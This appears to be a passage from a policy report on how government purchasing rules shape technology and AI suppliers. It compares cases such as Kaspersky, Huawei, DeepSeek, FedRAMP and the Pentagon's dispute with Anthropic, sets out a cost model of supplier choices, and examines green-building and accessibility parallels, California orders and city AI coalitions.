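The nine cases differ most in whether a supplier could have met the government's demand by changing what it did.

| Case | Demand | Could a supplier meet it? | What suppliers changed | Who gained | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | No Kaspersky software on federal computers | No | Moved data to Zurich and opened code to inspection | Rival antivirus firms | Courts upheld the ban |
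| Huawei | No Huawei equipment at agencies or their contractors | Not in the US; partly in Britain until 2020 | Repaired some faults that British inspectors found | Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung | US courts; a British oversight board |
| DeepSeek | No DeepSeek AI on official systems | Not while based in China | No known safety change | American developers | Courts can review the 2026 order |
| FedRAMP | Security controls for cloud services | Yes | Rebuilt systems or made government versions | Large providers | Assessors the provider pays, then officials |
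| CMMC | Protection of military information | Yes, at a cost | Some prepared for outside assessment | Assessment firms, until the 2026 suspension | Mostly self-assessment since July 2026 |
| France and China | Technology free of foreign control | Only by giving up control or moving engineering | American firms licensed technology to French-run clouds | Domestic suppliers | Courts in France; little outside check in China |
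| Anthropic | Permission for any lawful use | Yes, by changing a contract | Nothing on the two disputed limits | Rival developers | Two courts, which disagreed |
| GSA clause | Data protection, notice of weaker guardrails, limits on foreign AI | Mostly | Too early to tell | American developers | Ordinary contract disputes |
| Pre-release testing | Early access to new models, formally voluntary | Yes | OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Large developers | No public appeal |

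The amount of government business at stake does not by itself explain how the companies responded. Kaspersky had less than $54,000 in federal licences but spent years reorganizing, mostly to reassure other customers, while Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite having an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### A model of the supplier's choice

A supplier that faces a new requirement can change its practice across the whole company, at a cost C. It can build a separate version for the government, at a cost D. Or it can stop selling to the government and lose G, the profit that depends on the government's approval. If it cares only about money, it chooses the option with the smallest of these three amounts.

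Suppose an agency tells a developer to keep the weights of the model it buys on a few closely monitored systems. The developer expects to earn $60 million in profit from agencies over three years. Securing every copy, including the ones its researchers use, would cost $120 million, partly because it would slow their work. Securing one isolated copy for the agency would cost $30 million, so the developer does that and leaves the other copies as they were.

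The agency then rewrites its rule to cover every copy of the model, so the isolated copy is no longer enough. Training a separate model just for the government would cost $500 million. Even the cheaper option of spending $120 million to comply is more than the $60 million the developer would lose by leaving, so it leaves. The agency loses its supplier, and the stricter rule doesn't protect anything.

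If banks and defence contractors also buy only from developers that meet the rule, the profit at stake might rise to $200 million. Securing every copy would then be the cheapest choice, and customers who never asked for the extra security would benefit too.

The developer also has to guess how long the rule will last. If it sees an even chance that officials will drop the requirement before enforcing it, ignoring the rule costs $100 million on average, less than the $120 million cost of complying. The Pentagon's sudden suspension of outside CMMC assessments makes that guess more reasonable.

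The model fits several cases. OpenAI and Anthropic built government versions of their products, as one would expect when D is low, while Google says it uses the same infrastructure for everyone. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day because C was tiny. For Kaspersky after 2018, C was irrelevant because no change of practice would have satisfied Congress.

Anthropic's case fits the model less well. Accepting the Pentagon's term would have required almost no engineering work, but the company refused because it thought the two uses were dangerous and contrary to its purpose. One can treat that objection as a very high C, but then the model explains the refusal only after the fact. C can also be lower than the engineering expense, because a developer that secures its weights against theft also protects its own most valuable asset.

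If a government applies a requirement to the model or the company instead of the product it buys, a developer can't comply by making a separate version for the government. But US courts have been more willing to uphold terms closely tied to the purchase, so these broader requirements are also easier to challenge.

### What government sales are worth to frontier developers

No public figures show how much of any frontier developer's revenue comes from governments. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports the company's estimate that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue was at risk from Defense Department work alone. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had just passed $19 billion, according to Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef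 as annual revenue surges* (2026).

| Business at stake | Amount per year | Share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement, at its maximum | $100 million | 0.5% |
| All Defense Department work ("hundreds of millions") | $200 million to $900 million | 1% to 5% |
| All customers who might react ("multiple billions") | For example, $2 billion to $5 billion | 11% to 26% |

The last two rows rest on forecasts that Anthropic made in court. These rows probably overstate the shares, because a month later Anthropic's revenue rate passed $30 billion. At that rate, the defence work would be between 0.7% and 3% of revenue. The share is smaller still for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024. A Pentagon agreement worth $100 million a year would be about 0.03% of that.

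Civilian sales may add very little for now, since Anthropic's $1 offer covers all three branches of the federal government, according to GSA (2025). A developer that accepts such a price presumably hopes for profitable sales later, so G includes expected profits as well as current ones. Expected profits are also easier to give up than an existing contract.

### How contractors and private customers raise the stakes

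Other buyers account for the gap between the second and third rows of the table. In July 2026 contractors were receiving requests from many sources to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). The exclusion then in force covered only work on Pentagon contracts, but some main contractors wrote their own broader forms, asking subcontractors to audit all their internal systems and those of their suppliers. Some also asked whether a subcontractor planned to use Anthropic's products in future. A few requests went to firms whose contracts did not contain the relevant clause.

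Main contractors had an obvious reason to ask subcontractors for too much. A false certification to the government can be a crime, and a contractor is less likely to sign one by mistake if it demands assurances of compliance from every subcontractor. A subcontractor with several customers could receive several different forms in a week, and dropping Claude altogether might be cheaper than working out what each one meant.

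A procurement dispute can also hurt companies that build on the developer's model. The design software firm Figma told investors in May 2026 that Anthropic's dispute with the US government could hurt Figma's federal sales, because it had built AI features on Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). If Figma switches models to protect those sales, Anthropic may also lose Figma's commercial business.

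All of this evidence concerns a ban. Contractors respond quickly to a ban because the forbidden product is easy to name and they can lose a contract for using it. A requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities would spread in the same way only if contractors feared liability for buying an untested model, or if private customers wanted the tests for themselves.

### Green building in California

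The best evidence that public purchasing can change what private customers buy comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification that awards points for features such as efficient energy use. They examined whether private developers, who were not bound by these policies, also registered more buildings for LEED.

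Simcoe and Toffel gathered data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with such policies were larger, richer and more environmentally minded than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers therefore compared 26 of them with 180 cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Prius cars, which they used as a sign of residents' environmental views. They also compared neighbouring cities that had no policy of their own with a separate matched group.

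| | Cities with a policy | Their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Cities compared with matched cities | 26 with 180 | 80 with 291 |
| Extra private LEED registrations per year | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Extra LEED-accredited professionals per year | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The result for neighbouring cities rules out one alternative explanation, that a city fond of green buildings quietly gives private ones faster planning permission. It cannot do that for buildings outside its boundary.

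Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Architects and builders did not want to train for a certificate that few clients requested, and developers did not want to request it while few architects understood it. The city's own buildings gave the professionals guaranteed work. Two other explanations fit the data less well. The policies did not have more effect in greener cities, as they should have if they had worked by making people aware of LEED, or in smaller cities with less competition, as they should have if they had worked by lowering prices.

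The evidence has weaknesses. When Simcoe and Toffel compared each city before and after its policy, the effect on private buildings in the adopting cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The effect in neighbouring cities remained significant. Professionals in those neighbouring cities had also begun gaining accreditation faster before the policies started, perhaps because they knew the policies were coming. The study counted registrations, so it does not show how much energy the buildings saved.

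### Section 508 and accessible software

Software is a closer parallel. Congress strengthened Section 508, the law on buying accessible technology, in 1998, and detailed standards took effect in 2001. Under these standards, for example, a blind official's screen reader must be able to read out the buttons in an expenses program. Suppliers fill in a form, developed by a trade association with GSA, that describes how well their products meet the standards.

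An accessible button is part of the code that every customer runs. Keeping a second, less accessible version for banks and universities would cost more than it saved, so D is higher than C and every customer gets the improvement.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in commercial software is due to Section 508. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there are no matched cities without it to compare. Software companies also faced lawsuits under other disability laws and demands from universities and foreign governments. Enforcement has been weak. Suppliers fill in the form themselves, and a 2023 GSA assessment found that most of the popular federal web pages and documents that agencies checked still did not fully meet the standards. Agencies had produced many of these themselves, which suggests that some were poorly placed to judge a supplier's work.

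### Would the same thing happen with AI?

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government is a small customer, where private buyers gain little from the standard, or where standards are already mature. The government is a smaller customer for AI than for construction. Governments paid for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, while defence work probably contributes a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's revenue.

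Whether private demand reinforces a procurement rule depends on the practice. LEED-certified buildings rent for about 3% to 5% more, so property developers had their own reason to want the certificate. A bank would similarly benefit from an AI agent that resists hijacking and might pay more for one. It would gain little from a model that refuses to help strangers make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Private demand is therefore unlikely to reinforce the safeguards that matter most to the public.

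AI looks more promising on the third point. It has no settled standard for testing model safety and few qualified assessors, so buyers and testing firms may be waiting for each other, as property developers and architects were. If many agencies asked for the same test of resistance to hijacking, testing firms would have a reason to train staff, and a hospital could then order the same test. The danger is that everyone settles on a bad test. Simcoe and Toffel also point out that a sharp pass mark can lead suppliers to stop just above it when they would otherwise have done better.

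AI developers can spread a change faster than builders can, because improving a shared model improves it for all customers at once, while each green building needs its own decision. How far a procurement requirement spreads therefore depends heavily on whether the developer can meet it for the government alone.

| Practice a government might require | How easily can a developer limit it to the government? | Likely benefit to other customers |
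|---|---|---|
| Filters and account monitoring | Easily | Small |
| Security of the copy that serves agencies | Easily, with an isolated installation | Small |
| Refusals trained into the model | With some effort, by training a government version | Moderate |
| Security of every copy of the weights | Hardly at all | Large, if the developer stays |
| Tests of a shared model for dangerous capabilities | Hardly at all | Large, if the developer acts on the results |

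The GSA clause and FedRAMP mostly leave out the last two practices, testing and securing every copy of a model. Testing looks easier to achieve through purchasing, because it costs far less and a developer is less likely to give up government sales over it.

### Buyers who disagree

In March 2026, less than four weeks after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). It gave officials 120 days to recommend certifications in which companies seeking state contracts would explain how they prevent misuse of their technology. The order names illegal sexual content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance. It also requires the state's chief information security officer to review new federal supply-chain designations. If the officer finds one improper, officials must help state agencies keep buying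 from the designated company.

Three months later, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced an agreement with Anthropic that let state agencies, cities and counties buy Claude at half price, with free training. Anthropic thus had a large public customer that did not object to its limits on surveillance while another was excluding it partly because of those limits.

*California issues executive order on procurement*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, advises suppliers to meet California's civil rights requirements without going against federal preferences. That may be difficult if, for example, California asks a developer to show that it tests its model for racial bias and corrects what it finds, while a federal official regards the correction as ideological. If no single version of the model satisfies both, the developer has a strong reason to make two. Disagreement between governments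 therefore makes safeguards more likely to vary by customer.

Governments' purchasing power adds up when they want the same thing. Neither the US federal government nor California wants a foreign intelligence service to steal the weights of a model it uses, so a common security requirement would increase their leverage over a developer without forcing it to choose between them.

The Bloomberg Government commentary *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that AI vendors cannot afford to leave the state's market. This is more plausible for a firm that sells software to motor vehicle offices than for a frontier developer. The median value of more than 600 state AI contracts was about $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026).

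California has relied on regulation for the most serious risks, and developers cannot avoid regulation by giving up state contracts. Its March order on purchasing does not mention model weights or tests for dangerous capabilities. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to study whether large frontier developers should have to host independent inspectors in their laboratories, have their risk assessments verified and build a "kill switch" for their models. It also proposed widening the list of incidents that developers must report.

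### Cities that joined forces

Small buyers can also raise G by asking vendors for the same thing. Vendors were reluctant to tell San José how their AI products handled data, and its staff found that other governments had the same problem, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members.

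The coalition publishes a contract addendum that requires a vendor to plan for AI incidents, fix them and let the customer monitor and audit the system. It also has a FactSheet of 23 questions about how a product works, what data trained it and how well it performs. Vendors have to complete one to join the coalition.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. The results were poor:

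- 21 of the 39 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number.
- 22 received the lowest score for what they disclosed about training data. One said only that a vendor had collected its data "with proprietary methods".
- None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so agencies could not compare products.

Vendors often treated the form as advertising, since the coalition puts many completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry. They also worried about lawsuits and competitors. The coalition checks mainly that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate, whereas a building gets a LEED plaque only after an outside body approves it. The FactSheets did help some agencies start a conversation, and vendors sometimes disclosed more once they trusted the official asking. But if 600 buyers accept empty answers, they have little more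 influence together than one buyer has alone.

### Purchases that bypass the rules

Governments get many AI products without negotiating a contract themselves. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, concluded that cities get most of their AI through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations and contracts that another government has already negotiated. One city's trial of generative AI cost $5. The study did not count purchases and its interviews leaned towards large cities, so "most" is an impression rather than a measured share. The problem also occurs at federal level, where GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that vendors sometimes introduced AI capabilities on their own initiative.

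Cities let employees make small purchases unsupervised because these used to carry little risk. But an employee who pastes residents' medical records into a free transcription tool can do more damage than one who buys unsuitable office furniture, and the city has no contract in which to include a safety requirement.

Even formal contracts contain few provisions on AI risks. The Federation of American Scientists analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of their provisions were standard boilerplate. Only 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These are shares of provisions, so one good clause in a long contract would barely raise them, but agencies clearly devote most of their contracts to other things.

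Three of the seven cities Johnson and colleagues studied set up a separate review for AI, which can cover free products as well as expensive ones. The review works best when reviewers can stop a purchase. In one city, a vendor told the IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and she refused to buy the product because city policy required the review. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though vendors did not answer reviewers' questions.

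Shared contracts could help, because one state can negotiate good terms that hundreds of cities then adopt. But if that state forgets to ask about security, every city that adopts its contract has the same gap.

### Five tests for capture

Five questions help show how easily a security rule could come to serve favoured suppliers or a government's own political preferences:

- **Published criteria.** Can a supplier find out in advance what it must do?
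- **Neutrality on origin.** Does the rule treat suppliers alike wherever they come from?
- **Public evidence.** Can outsiders examine the evidence for the danger?
- **Route to readmission.** Can a supplier that fails become eligible again by changing its behaviour?
- **Independent review.** Can someone without a stake in the outcome correct a bad decision?

France and China have separate rows below because their results differ.

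| Case | Criteria | Neutral on origin | Evidence | Readmission | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Huawei (US) | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Partly | No | Mostly | Barely | Yes |
| FedRAMP | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| CMMC | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weak since July 2026 |
| France | Yes | No | Partly | By changing owners | Yes |
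| China | Partly | No | No | By moving engineering to China | No |
| Anthropic | Partly | Yes | Partly, after it sued | Unclear | Yes |
| GSA clause | Mostly | No | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-release testing | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |

The tests alone do not show whether capture occurred. The Kaspersky case fails three of them, even though American rivals had almost no federal business to gain. FedRAMP does well on most of them, yet it favoured large providers and approved a Microsoft product its own reviewers did not trust.

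Failing the origin test matters less when a foreign government could misuse the product, as long as officials treat similar suppliers alike. The civilian order on DeepSeek, which leaves out other Chinese developers, does not meet that standard, and neither does the market-access condition in the European Commission's cloud proposal.

The Anthropic case passes the origin test but still raises the most serious doubts about a government's motives. The 2018 statute was public, but nothing in it indicated that a supplier could become a supply-chain risk by openly insisting on a contract term. Anthropic's rivals benefited even though no rule named them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run AI on its classified networks, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. The evidence suggests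 that the government was more interested in getting its own terms accepted than in protecting those firms.

Court review has been a limited safeguard. Judges upheld the Kaspersky and Huawei bans and one of the two designations of Anthropic, usually because the courts gave officials wide discretion over national security. But the lawsuits forced the government to explain its decisions, and much of what the public knows about the Anthropic decision comes from court records.

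Publishing a rule in draft has mixed effects. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA's final clause includes changes industry groups had requested. Some of these changes, such as the cap on removal costs, mainly helped suppliers, but anyone could read the drafts and object.

The unpublished framework for pre-release testing lacks that protection. This does little harm while agencies ignore participation in the testing when they buy, but it would matter if they began to require participation.
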